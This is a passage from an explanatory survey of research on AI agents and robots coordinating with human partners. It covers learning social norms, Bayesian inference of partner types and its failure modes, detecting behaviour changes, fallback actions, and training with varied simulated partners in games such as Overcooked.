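They calculate it from movement. r<sub>other</sub> rises with the other player's average speed so far, and r<sub>self</sub> rises with the player's own average and current speed. In smooth games, the two players' angles quickly add up to about 90°. A smaller sum means both are pushing ahead, and a larger sum means both are holding back. Outside the game, speed is a poor guide to motives, since someone who crosses slowly because of a bad knee would count as generous.

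Under the third principle, advantage awareness, the better-placed player goes first. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds and counted how often the vehicle crossed first. It did so more often when it started closer or faster. Even from equal starts, it crossed first more often than the pedestrian, which the researchers attributed to its smaller collision penalty. For this principle, the agent is given a rule rather than a running score. It speeds up at the start if it has the advantage and otherwise holds its speed. Later in the game, it is more assertive as the vehicle and more yielding as the pedestrian.

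The researchers tested five small, fast language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. Even these were too slow to play live, so each model took over one player for two seconds at 6,924 points in the recorded games, while the other player followed their recorded path. The neural network then estimated the chances of a collision and of crossing first.

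When the prompt only described the game, four of the five models were more likely than the human players to cause collisions. GPT-5.4-Mini was less likely to cause them, but gave up priority too often. Telling the models to first predict the other player's intention made little difference. Telling them to fear collisions more than they valued crossing first prevented collisions, but made them yield much more than people do. When the prompt included the three principles, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama caused fewer expected collisions than people and crossed first about as often.

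For live games, Yang and colleagues trained small neural networks to copy DeepSeek's choices under each of the four prompts. Another 24 adults played 72 games each with these networks. The norm-based network and its human partners together earned nearly four times as much as the baseline pairs. They also earned 51% more than pairs with the intention-prompt network, 43% more than the human pairs in the first experiment, and 12% more than pairs with the cautious-prompt network.

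The fourfold figure depends heavily on the scoring, since one collision loses more points than a perfect game earns. By the same figures, the cautious network's pairs also beat human pairs, by about 28%, so caution alone accounts for most of the improvement. An agent that yields too much loses its bonus, but its partner usually collects it. Excessive caution would do more harm on a road where other cars were waiting behind.

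The study also compares the principles with plain imitation. When the programs played one another, networks trained on the human recordings scored lower than the norm-based network. Of the imitation networks, the one trained only on the smoothest games did worst, because its training data included no examples of a pair recovering from a bad start.

These results are promising, but they come from a simplified game run by one university. No language model played against a person in real time, nobody could swerve, and no children or people over 55 took part.

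### Inferring norms from compliance and violation

In the crossing study, researchers found the norms and wrote them into the prompt, but an agent that joins an unfamiliar household has to learn them by watching people. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) treats each possible norm as a hypothesis, much as earlier sections treated types of partner. The agent assumes that everyone has their own desires but that most people follow the same norms. If people keep passing up something they would normally want, the agent considers it more likely that a norm prohibits it.

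The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each norm separately. To predict how people would act under a norm, it uses the Boltzmann rule and lowers the value of any action the norm forbids.

Suppose a robot wonders whether the household has a norm against eating from the top shelf of the fridge. It starts with a probability of 0.1. Without such a norm, a hungry person would take something from that shelf half the time, and with it only one time in twenty. (The numbers are again invented.)

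| What the robot sees | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 |
| Five people leave the shelf alone | 0.73 |
| A sixth person takes something from it | 0.22 |
| Someone tells that person off | 0.92 |

The last row assumes that people object to 80% of breaches if the norm exists, and to 2% of the same acts if it doesn't. Seeing such an act is therefore strong evidence for the norm if somebody objects, and against it if nobody does.

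Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiment left out such reactions. Their learner watched three experienced agents gather apples beside a river that gradually became polluted. It considered 68 possible norms. The experienced agents followed five of these, including a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it got too dirty. The learner had learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions of steps.

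The learner also inferred many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it was confident about were real. For instance, it concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions. It makes such mistakes partly because it can't distinguish what people usually do from what they insist on. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls these descriptive and injunctive norms.

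The learner made the opposite mistake with a duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed. The learner mistook these failures for the absence of a duty, and after 300 steps it gave the norm a probability of only 0.4. A robot could make the same mistake in a household where everyone is supposed to clear their own plate but one person's hands are too weak to carry a plate.

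Language models don't need a list of 68 candidates, but they are worse at learning from what they see. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put models into simulated places such as a café, where everyone else knew an arbitrary hidden norm. The norm might be about how to queue or which door to leave by. Anyone who broke it got a visible red cross. After 200 steps of learning, the model had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

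Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm rather than following it. The best human result for each norm, averaged across norms, was 88.0%.

The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they watched people comply. GPT-5.6 Sol at one point believed it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It watched others make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but changed its mind only when it was punished with a red cross itself. The human participants mostly reported learning from others, or from both others and their own experience. A care-home robot that learns only from its own mistakes has to upset or endanger someone each time it learns a norm.

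Real reactions can also be harder to read than a red cross. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed six models in simulated group chats with hidden norms. The models apologised or changed course after 80.4% of direct rebukes, but after only 61.4% of mocking ones. Their own habits also interfered with compliance. They complied 99.3% of the time when the group used first names, but 64.3% when it used formal titles.

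All this favours telling an agent the local norms wherever someone can state them. Watching people is still useful for learning the norms they follow but can't put into words.

### When norms conflict or do harm

An agent may know everyone's norms and still be unable to satisfy them all. One member of a family may expect a robot to serve the eldest first, while another expects it to serve the guest first. Often the robot can avoid breaking either norm, for example by putting all the plates on the table at once. This takes a little longer but is safe whichever expectation the robot encounters.

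If no such action exists, the agent has to weigh the breaches. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan subtract an expected penalty from the payoff of each action:

value = payoff − Σ<sub>ν</sub> P(ν) × C(ν) × breach(ν)

For each norm ν, P(ν) is the probability that the norm exists, C(ν) is how much a breach matters, and breach(ν) is 1 if the action breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. If the agent learns C from how strongly people object, it will favor those who complain loudest and give almost no weight to a resident who can't speak or has given up complaining. C should therefore reflect the harm a breach does, including harm to people who don't protest.

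Designers can look for some conflicts between norms before deploying an agent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to write rules for an assistive robot together with their exceptions. For example, the robot might call for help when someone falls, unless the person has asked it not to. Software then checks the rules in pairs and as a whole set, though this covers only norms that someone has written down. If the designers can't find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, the paper recommends halting development.

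Following a sensible norm too rigidly can also hurt the people it should protect. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of AI moderators that apply a ban on slurs even to members of a minority who have reclaimed a slur. One remedy it suggests is contractualist reasoning, which means looking for rules that everyone affected could accept.

Harmful norms are a more serious problem, because an agent that is good at learning norms will learn these too. Some of the norms in NormGym reserve doors or seats for people with a certain shirt colour, and Li and colleagues count compliance as success. That scoring is reasonable in a test of learning, but complying with such a norm in a real café could amount to discrimination. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that chat agents that adapt well may copy a group's toxic behaviour.

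In the crossing study, the agent yields more when it plays a pedestrian and pushes ahead more when it plays a vehicle, because the pedestrian loses more in a collision. This matches how the participants played and helps two players take different roles. On a street, it would mean that the people most easily hurt must give way, including children who have never learned to.

The penalty formula lets an agent believe that a norm exists without obeying it. The agent can assign a high probability to a harmful norm's existence and set C to zero. It will then expect others to follow the norm, and to object when it doesn't, without taking part itself. Someone still has to judge which norms are harmful, and an outsider may judge badly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a custom that looks pointless may help sustain a group's other norms. A robot should therefore go along with odd customs that place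 little burden on anyone, and refuse those that injure or exclude someone.

Suppose a family has got used to answering for a grandfather with dementia, even when he could answer himself. Nobody objects, so a robot that learns by watching them will also direct questions about him to his daughter, but it should ask him first.

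## What happens when a partner changes or fits none of the agent's models?

The grandfather may answer clearly on Monday and be confused on Tuesday. He may also have a difficulty that isn't on the robot's list of types. HBA's convergence theorem covers neither case, because it assumes that a partner has one fixed type from the list.

### A partner who switches types

Albrecht and colleagues show how the usual calculation fails with a partner who switches between two types. One type always does A and the other always does B, and a fair coin toss picks the partner's type before every round. In the kitchen, A might be taking a pan from the robot's hand and B waiting for the robot to put it on the counter.

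Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities and the person does A, then B. The product posterior multiplies the probabilities that each type gave to the two actions:

- "Always A" has a likelihood of 1 × 0 = 0.
- "Always B" has a likelihood of 0 × 1 = 0.

Bayes' rule now divides zero by zero, so the robot has no posterior. Later observations can't fix this, because both products stay at zero.

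Replacing the zeros with small probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If each type takes the unexpected action 1% of the time, the robot can compute a posterior, but it depends only on which action is ahead and by how much. A lead of two makes one type 9,801 times as probable as the other, although the partner is still equally likely to take either action next.

The sum posterior adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

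L(H | θ) = π(b<sub>0</sub> | H<sub>0</sub>, θ) + π(b<sub>1</sub> | H<sub>1</sub>, θ) + … + π(b<sub>t−1</sub> | H<sub>t−1</sub>, θ)

After A and B, both types have a likelihood of 1, so each gets a probability of 0.5. If the person does A in 52 of 100 rounds, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. They approach the true value of 0.5 as the rounds continue.

But the sum posterior can be wrong about a partner who never changes. In another of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the partner always does A, and the robot considers the types "always A" and "A or B with equal probability". After t rounds, the sums are t and t/2, so the robot gives the true type a probability of 2/3 and the false one 1/3, however many rounds it observes. It therefore always gives B a probability of 1/6, though B never happens. The product posterior gives the true type a probability of 0.97 after five rounds, and this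 approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior finds the true mix of types if two averages fall to zero as the interaction goes on:

- Overlap, which measures how far different types predict the same observed action.
- Stochasticity, which measures how random each type's own behaviour is.

In the example with the false 1/3, the overlap is 0.75 and the stochasticity is 0.5. The proof also omits the prior, which cancels only if every type starts with the same probability. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula would keep giving those same values forever for the partner who switches by flipping a fair coin.

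The types in the soup example fail both conditions, since experts, novices and people with a weak grip all hesitate sometimes. With the priors used there, the sum posterior would converge to a probability of only about 0.10 for weak grip when the person has one.

Two partners can also change together. Suppose two flatmates each cook half the time, and one always washes up when the other cooks. A robot that tracks them separately will expect both to be cooking at once a quarter of the time. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed a correlated posterior, which assigns a probability to each combination of the partners' types. It learns such patterns under the same conditions as the sum posterior, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people.

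### Forgetting old evidence

A simple way to follow a changing person is to give old observations less weight, as HBA did in its Prisoner's Dilemma games. One version raises each probability in the product to a power that shrinks with age:

L(H | θ) = π(b<sub>t−1</sub> | H<sub>t−1</sub>, θ) × π(b<sub>t−2</sub> | H<sub>t−2</sub>, θ)<sup>λ</sup> × π(b<sub>t−3</sub> | H<sub>t−3</sub>, θ)<sup>λ²</sup> × …

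With λ = 1, this is the ordinary product posterior. With λ = 0.5, each observation counts half as much as the one after it.

Suppose someone takes ten objects from the soup robot without hesitating, then sprains a wrist. With λ = 1, the robot would set the pan down only after they hesitated 13 times in a row, compared with twice if λ = 0.5.

A robot that forgets old evidence also forgets warnings. Someone whose grip has always been weak may hesitate ten times and then take a spoon smoothly, which such people do one time in five. With λ = 0.5, that one smooth response is enough for the robot to hand over the next pan directly. A designer can reduce this risk by making the robot forget reassuring evidence faster than evidence of a problem. The robot will then scald fewer people whose grip is still weak, though it will be too careful with people who have recovered.

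### Detecting a change

With change detection, an agent keeps its old evidence about a partner until the partner's behaviour suggests that the evidence no longer applies. Bayesian changepoint detection, for example, assigns a probability to each possible length of time since the last change. Other methods predict the partner's next action and check for a jump in prediction error.

Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, compared methods for detecting changes in a partner's behavior, using two simulated robot arms sharing a 60 by 40 cm workspace. One arm switched once, without warning, from one of four behaviors to another: helping, competing for the object, blocking the other arm or barely moving. The researchers counted a collision whenever the ends of the arms came within 10 cm of each other. After the switch,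 an arm without change detection had 2.34 collisions per episode, while arms with it averaged 1.11.

The methods differed greatly in how quickly they detected a switch. Naik and colleagues' own program detected 86% of switches within three time steps, or 150 milliseconds. Bayesian changepoint detection detected 58%, and the slowest method 30%. Faster detection did not reliably reduce collisions. The method with the fewest collisions detected 62% of switches within three steps, while one that detected 83% had the most collisions of any detector.

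The benefit disappeared in a further test with longer episodes. The arm without detection had 2.4 collisions after the switch, compared with 2.6 for an arm told exactly when the switch happened. Naik and colleagues found that the informed arm changed its movement so abruptly that it briefly came too close to its partner. A robot therefore needs to change its own behaviour safely as well as notice that its partner has changed. All the partners followed scripts, so the experiment doesn't show how well these methods detect changes in people.

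Sometimes a partner seems to change because a different person has taken their place. If a child takes over from the cook at the counter, the robot should start a new estimate instead of concluding that the cook has become clumsy. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues studied teams whose members come and go without notice in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2023). They used graph neural networks, which can handle any number of teammates, to infer each teammate's type, predict their actions and estimate the value of the team's joint actions.

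### People who learn and tire

People can get better at a task within a few attempts. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), participants shared control of a robotic hand with an AI policy. Their average time to finish a set of tasks fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. A robot that estimated their skill only from the first trial would soon give them more help than they needed.

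A single type can describe a partner who learns in a predictable way, so change detection is more useful for events that no type predicts, such as a sprained wrist.

*Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) tested a robot that refined its model of a person over repeated rounds of painting. The 32 participants preferred versions that adapted to where they moved, and reported that these versions got in their way less. But the participants had first practised until their performance was steady, so the study is better evidence about differences between people than about people who are still learning.

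Tiredness may cause measurable changes in a person's body before it affects their work. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes systems that give more help when variation in a person's heart rate indicates stress. It also reports that people find a robot less stressful over time. Signs of stress on someone's first day could therefore come from the robot itself, and a sudden increase in help might make the stress worse.

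The agent's own adaptation also makes a partner harder to model. If a robot slows down because a person hesitates, and the person hesitates because they can't tell what the slow robot is doing, each response will seem to confirm the robot's estimate of the person. The robot could more easily find out which of them is causing the hesitation if it kept its own behaviour steady for a few handovers.

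### When no type is true

A posterior compares the types on the agent's list only with one another. Albrecht and colleagues stress that it is "no measure of truth", so an agent can become almost certain of a type that is wrong but less wrong than the others.

Suppose the person taking objects from the soup robot can't see on their left side. They hesitate whenever the robot comes from the left and never when it comes from the right. After ten approaches from each side, the robot gives "novice" a probability of 99.6%, because a novice's 40% chance of hesitating is closest to the 50% rate it has observed. The best response to a novice is a direct handover, so the robot may offer a full pan from the left, where the person can't see it.

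An agent can sometimes complete its task even when none of its models of its partner is correct. Suppose a robot and a person meet in the narrow passage from the first section, but stopping is not an option. The person alternates between left and right, starting with left. The robot considers two models, both false. One predicts that the person always goes right, and the other predicts that the person repeats the sequence left, right, right. Both correctly predict that the person will go right on the second attempt, so the two get past each other.

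If the robot's only type goes right, left, right, left, the robot will pick the wrong side at every attempt while expecting each one to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types critical if it can cause the agent to keep taking actions that it believes will work without ever finishing the task.

A false list of partner types provably does not reduce the agent's chance of completing the task if two conditions hold. The list must not be critical, and the agent must choose only actions that it might also have chosen if it had known the true types. This result assumes that the agent values late completion as much as early completion. A stricter condition, probabilistic bisimulation, also guarantees that the agent has the same chance of finishing by any given time as if it had known the true types. Software can check this condition, but only if the designer can describe the partner's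 true behaviour.

These results concern completion only. A robot that delivers the soup after scalding someone has still completed the task.

Adding a model that the agent learns during the interaction can free it from relying on its predefined list. In the passage, almost any learning method would soon detect the alternation, and the posterior would shift towards the learned model. But the designer still has to choose what information the learned model can use. With the person who can't see on the left, a model that records the direction of each approach would capture the pattern, but one that counts only hesitations would not.

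### Testing whether a type is plausible

An agent can also test a hypothesis by itself, without comparing it with others. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, describe a test that runs during the interaction:

1. For each situation so far, the agent draws an action from the hypothesis. This gives a simulated record to set beside the person's real one.
2. It scores how well each record fits the hypothesis and averages the differences between the scores over time.
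3. It simulates N more records and compares each with the first simulated record in the same way. These differences show how much variation to expect by chance if the hypothesis is true.
4. It fits a bell curve, which may lean to one side, to these differences. If the curve's height at the real difference is less than 1% of its peak, the agent rejects the hypothesis.

One score compares the probability of each observed action under the hypothesis with the probability of the most likely action. Another compares how often each action occurred with how often the hypothesis predicted it. The agent can test a single type or its weighted mixture of types.

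Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 steps each, with partners who chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions using probabilities that changed at random. The hypothesis was true in half of the runs. With N = 50, most combinations of scores led to the right verdict at nearly 100% of steps. With N = 10, average accuracy was 90%. The frequency score did very badly when used alone, because over time all the random partners used each action about equally often.

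Those averages cover thousands of steps, so they are weak evidence about the first ten handovers, when it is most important for a robot to detect whether its partner types are wrong.

The test was also less reliable with partners who responded to the agent's actions. It usually accepted true hypotheses, but its accuracy with false ones was mixed. The agent's own choices determined which parts of the partner's behaviour it saw, so a hypothesis that was wrong only about the unseen parts looked correct. When the agent acted at random, it saw more of the partner's behaviour and accuracy improved, though it stayed fairly low for partners controlled by neural networks. Acting at random would be a poor way to learn about a person during tasks where a wrong move could injure them, such as carrying hot soup.

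Someone with no feeling in their fingers might take every spoon as smoothly as an expert, so the test would not detect the problem, and the danger would appear only with a hot pan. The test could also miss someone who can't see on their left. If the robot approached from the left at random four times in ten, that person would hesitate as often as a novice, and none of the scores takes the robot's direction into account.

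A simpler safeguard is to add "none of these" to the list of types. Suppose this type has a prior of 5%, predicts hesitation half the time, and has the same payoffs as weak grip. Its probability rises to 24% after the 20 approaches to the person who can't see on the left. A direct handover is then worth about −5, so the robot sets the pan down. The added type does not protect the person with numb fingers, because ten smooth responses reduce its probability to about 0.02%.

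### When the training data favour the wrong response

An agent can identify a partner's type correctly and still have learned the wrong response to it. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, trace this problem to an uneven mix of individuals within a type. They illustrate it with real data on two treatments for kidney stones:

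| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for both small and large stones, but doctors used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. An agent that assumes all the patients are one type will therefore prefer closed surgery.

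A kitchen robot could make this mistake if it began by handing pans directly to people who looked strong and setting them down for people who looked frail. It might record fewer spills after direct handovers even if setting the pan down were safer for both groups.

Xing and colleagues correct for the uneven mix by weighting each result:

weight = P(policy | type) ÷ P(policy | type, individual)

Doctors used open surgery for 50% of all patients but only 24% of those with small stones, so each result from open surgery on small stones gets a weight of about 2. Each result from open surgery on large stones gets about 0.65. With this correction, the agent estimated 84% for open surgery and 79% for closed, while a standard learning method estimated 77% and 83%.

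More data doesn't remove the bias if the mix of training teammates stays uneven. In a simulated hunting game, Xing and colleagues changed how often each teammate appeared in training, although the same policy was best with all of them. Four existing methods shifted towards whichever worse policy the mix favoured. Observing a teammate for 15 steps instead of 5 raised these methods' share of correct choices by only about ten percentage points, and they remained about 40 points behind the corrected method.

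The correction works only if the agent knows which individual each result came from and no other hidden factor affects both the agent's choices and the results. A robot in a public building may not know whom it is dealing with or whether such a factor exists.

### What to do when the models fail

An agent that has reason to doubt its types needs an action that doesn't depend on them. Albrecht and colleagues suggest a maximin strategy, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the soup example, the worst payoff is −40 for a direct handover and 4 for setting the pan down, so the robot sets it down.

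But a maximin choice can be as dangerous as any other if the list of types is wrong. If the designer left out weak grip, the worst payoffs would be 6 for a direct handover and 5 for setting the pan down, so a robot using this cautious rule would hand the pan over. The designer should therefore base the worst case on what could physically happen, such as the person letting go, even if no type on the list predicts it.

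Four fallback actions are common, and each can cause harm in the wrong situation:

| Action | Useful when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The person needs more time to see and react | A pot is boiling over, or the slow arm blocks the person's way |
| Ask | The person can answer and there is time to wait | The person can't hear or judge the danger, or the question distracts them from a hot pan |
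| Hand over control | The person is ready and able to take over | They haven't noticed, have their hands full, or are tired or impaired |
| Stop | The robot is somewhere harmless | It is holding a hot pan over someone or supporting their weight |

It is especially risky for a robot to hand over control because the person has begun to behave strangely, since a sudden illness may have left them unable to do the task. Feeling in control also differs from being safe. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), participants gave their highest safety rating to a mode that left them in full control of the robot, which one said "wasn't moving on its own". They also found that mode more physically tiring, which could matter a great deal to someone with a weak arm.

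Machines often stop by default, but a robot that stops halfway through handing someone a pan may leave them holding more weight than they can manage. The robot should keep its grip until the pan is on a stable surface. When the concern is where the person will move next, the robot can also forecast a wider range of movements, as a later section explains.

The order of these actions matters too. A robot that asks "Can you take this?" while holding a pan over someone's lap needs a quick, correct answer. If it first sets the pan down out of reach, the person can take their time, and a wrong answer does no immediate harm. This requires a clear surface nearby, so the robot should check for one before it picks up the pan.

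## Does training with varied simulated partners prepare an agent for real people?

An agent needs its fallback actions less often if it has already practised with partners like the one in front of it. Population training tries to provide this practice in two stages. The designer first creates a pool of simulated partners who behave differently, then trains the agent to find the policy π with the highest average score across the pool:

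average score = [J(π, p<sub>1</sub>) + J(π, p<sub>2</sub>) + … + J(π, p<sub>K</sub>)] ÷ K

Here J(π, p<sub>1</sub>) is the team's score when the agent plays with the first of K partners. The partners stop learning before the second stage begins, so the agent has to adapt to them.

The agent maximises its average payoff across the training pool, so the mix of partners acts as a prior over whom it will meet. Suppose 19 in 20 partners are experts, the other has a weak grip, and the agent can't tell them apart. With the payoffs from the soup example, handing the pan over directly averages 7.5 and setting it down averages 4.95, so the agent learns to hand it to everyone. It does this even though its training included partners with a weak grip, whom the handover scalds. It would learn to set the pan down only if more than about one partner in ten had a weak grip, or if the designer gave difficult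 partners extra weight, as the next section explains.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, and much of the later work builds on it. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play in Overcooked. The agents developed different conventions even though only their random starting points differed.

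To represent differences in skill, the researchers kept three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it had reached half its final score, and one from the end of training. Training 32 agents therefore produced 96 partners.

Training with less skilled versions of the partners made a large difference. When the agent played with a human proxy, a program that imitates recordings of people, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with finished experts alone. With partners who acted at random, the average was 8.6 if the agent's training had included the less skilled versions and 1.0 if it had not. Giving the training partners different network designs as well did not improve the results.

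Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. They scored higher with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained through self-play, in a group of agents that learned together, or with a model that imitated human play. They also preferred it as a partner.

However, a half-trained network is a crude stand-in for a novice. An untrained one presses buttons at random, whereas a human beginner might believe the soup needs two onions instead of three and make the same mistake in every game. A half-trained network is an even worse model of an expert with weakness in one hand, who knows what to do but can't physically do all of it.

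Separate training runs can also produce less variety than the designer expects. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method in its own version of Overcooked. Most of the partners specialised in fetching onions, so the agent that trained with them rarely had to fetch any itself. When paired with new partners, the agent never put an onion in the pot, and it scored zero with the partner that suited it least.

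### Newer ways to create varied partners

PopGen, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, uses a language model to create partners with different strategies. The model writes many short descriptions of how a partner might play, such as a cook who concentrates on carrying onions to the pot. It then selects the best descriptions and writes a program for each. A model that can interpret images checks whether the program behaves as described, and another model suggests corrections. The finished programs matched their descriptions in about two-thirds of the checks.

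The researchers tested the resulting agent in four games with hand-written partners it had never met. It had the highest average score in all four, though in two its lead over the best rival was within the variation between training runs. In Overcooked, its worst-case utility averaged 31.2 points, compared with 11.2 for the best rival. But the standard deviation across its five training runs was 44.6, so one run might protect the worst-off partner much better than another.

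In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create varied partners by penalising them for getting close to a chosen situation, such as standing in a certain part of a kitchen, so each partner has to find another way to do its job. The agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself, without being told what is blocked.

In one test, four agents had to spread out over four destinations. With this method, teams of agents from separate training runs averaged 957 points out of a possible 990 or so, while the best competing method averaged 236. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring, pairs from separate runs averaged 316 with this method and 175 with the best competing one.

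A blocked state is somewhat like an impairment, since someone who can't bend down also has to work around part of the kitchen. But as training continues, the method becomes less likely to block essential situations, such as picking up a plate. When Kang and colleagues removed this rule, the average score with unfamiliar agents in the Counter Circuit kitchen fell from 168 to 119. Those agents had all learned the whole task, so the test couldn't show whether practice with more severely limited partners would help the agent work with someone who can't pick up a plate.

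Cross-Environment Co-Play, from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, builds on Jha and colleagues' self-play in varied kitchens. It uses self-play to train a pool of partners, then trains the final agent with them, with the kitchens varied in both stages.

A simple game shows why the second stage helps. The game has two goals, and two agents score only when they both stand on the same one. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions coped well with new positions, but when their partner was also new, they scored about half as much as the Co-Play agent. Varying the goal positions had not stopped them from forming conventions that new partners didn't share.

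The Co-Play agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which requires it to anticipate its partner. This seems to help it recognise the partner's skill. In one situation, the agent holds an onion, a nearby pot needs two more and a pot further away needs only one. With a well-trained partner, the agent uses the nearby pot and relies on the partner to bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the further pot itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking. When the agent played with people, the researchers could estimate players' skill from its network, and the estimates loosely matched the experience players reported.

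**Learning from earlier games.** An agent can use its history with the current partner instead of relying on one policy for everyone. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on games that paired 36 partners with agents trained to suit each of them. The partners had hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes. The transformer takes up to five recent games as input and predicts what the best-suited agent would do next.

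CooT starts with no record of earlier games when it meets someone, and it adds each game only after the game ends. With unfamiliar artificial partners, it improved over about the first 15 games. When a different partner took over, it took one to six games to recover. It therefore suits a person who cooks with the robot every evening better than someone whose grip fails halfway through a meal. Keeping more than five games in the record made it perform worse, probably because the older ones no longer reflected how the pair worked together.

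*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes an agent that learns five or six distinct patterns of action and can switch between them during a game. One part of the agent's network tracks how the game is going and determines when to switch.

### Partners with human reaction times and perception

None of these methods limits how fast a simulated partner can react or how much it can perceive. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) build such limits into their partners and then train each partner to play as well as it can.

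They use a game in which two players land a spacecraft. The agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters, so neither can land alone and the agent can't override its partner. The partners have these limits, with delays that vary from moment to moment:

- A partner takes 80–110 milliseconds on average to process what it sees and another 60–80 to press a control.
- After acting, it needs 120–150 milliseconds on average before it can start another action, and it must hold each press for at least 80.
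- It notices a change in speed only when the change exceeds roughly 7–11%, and a change in tilt only above roughly 4.5–8%. The exact thresholds differ between partners.

To see whether these partners play like people, Simmons and colleagues asked 20 people from their department and among their colleagues to play ten games each. All were new to the game, and all played alone, controlling every thruster. The researchers then had 45 limited partners and 45 unlimited agents play from the same starting positions. They compared 22 features of play, such as how long each press lasted, and combined them into one measure called energy distance:

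distance = 2 × (average gap between a person and an agent) − (average gap between two people) − (average gap between two agents)

A distance of 0 would mean the two groups play identically. The limited partners were 4.12 from the human players, and the unlimited agents were 7.41 from them. When the researchers repeatedly split the human players into two random halves, the halves were typically 1.19 apart, and 95% of the distances were between 0.57 and 3.03. The limited partners are therefore more like people than the unlimited agents are, but still clearly different from people.

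| Feature of play | People | Limited partners | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Length of a main-engine press (milliseconds) | 562 | 353 | 98 |
| Time to correct a tilt (milliseconds) | 286 | 131 | 146 |
| Share of time using no controls | 45% | 31% | 45% |

The limited partners corrected a tilt in less than half the time people took. They also differed less from one another in how long they held the main engine, with a standard deviation of 49 milliseconds against 171 for people. A pool like this lacks the slowest and most unusual players found even in a group of 20 healthy colleagues.

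Simmons and colleagues next trained an agent with 45 limited partners and compared it with agents trained in three other ways. Each agent then played with new partners, some created by the same method as its training partners and some by the other methods.

| How the agent trained | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with partners of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| With limited partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
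| With a population of other agents | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Learning together with its partner | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Of the four agents, only the one trained with limited partners improved when it moved to other kinds. All four did worst with the limited partners, so its score rose partly because the other partners were easier, as Simmons and colleagues acknowledge.

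A fairer comparison uses only kinds of partners that were new to both agents. On that test, the agent trained with limited partners did about as well as its strongest rivals. It scored 4.5 points less than the population-trained agent and 4.0 more than Fictitious Co-Play, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

Some limited partners did far worse than others, although their delays were meant to cover only the ordinary range of human reaction times. Their scores with any one agent had a standard deviation of more than 100 points, compared with between 7 and 29 for the other kinds of partner. With these limited partners, the agent trained for them beat Fictitious Co-Play by 20.8 points, but the margin of error was almost as large. Its lead over the population-trained agent could have been due to chance.

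### Is more variety always better?

Teiletche and colleagues tested this by training agents with eight partners each and varying the number of distinct behaviours among those partners. With only one or two behaviours, every agent failed completely with at least one new partner. With three or more, worst-case utility rose sharply, and adding the fourth raised the average score by 34%. Adding more than four helped little, because the first few already covered most of what a cook can do in the simulated kitchen. A real kitchen has more jobs and more ways to do them, so training for one would presumably require more distinct behaviours.

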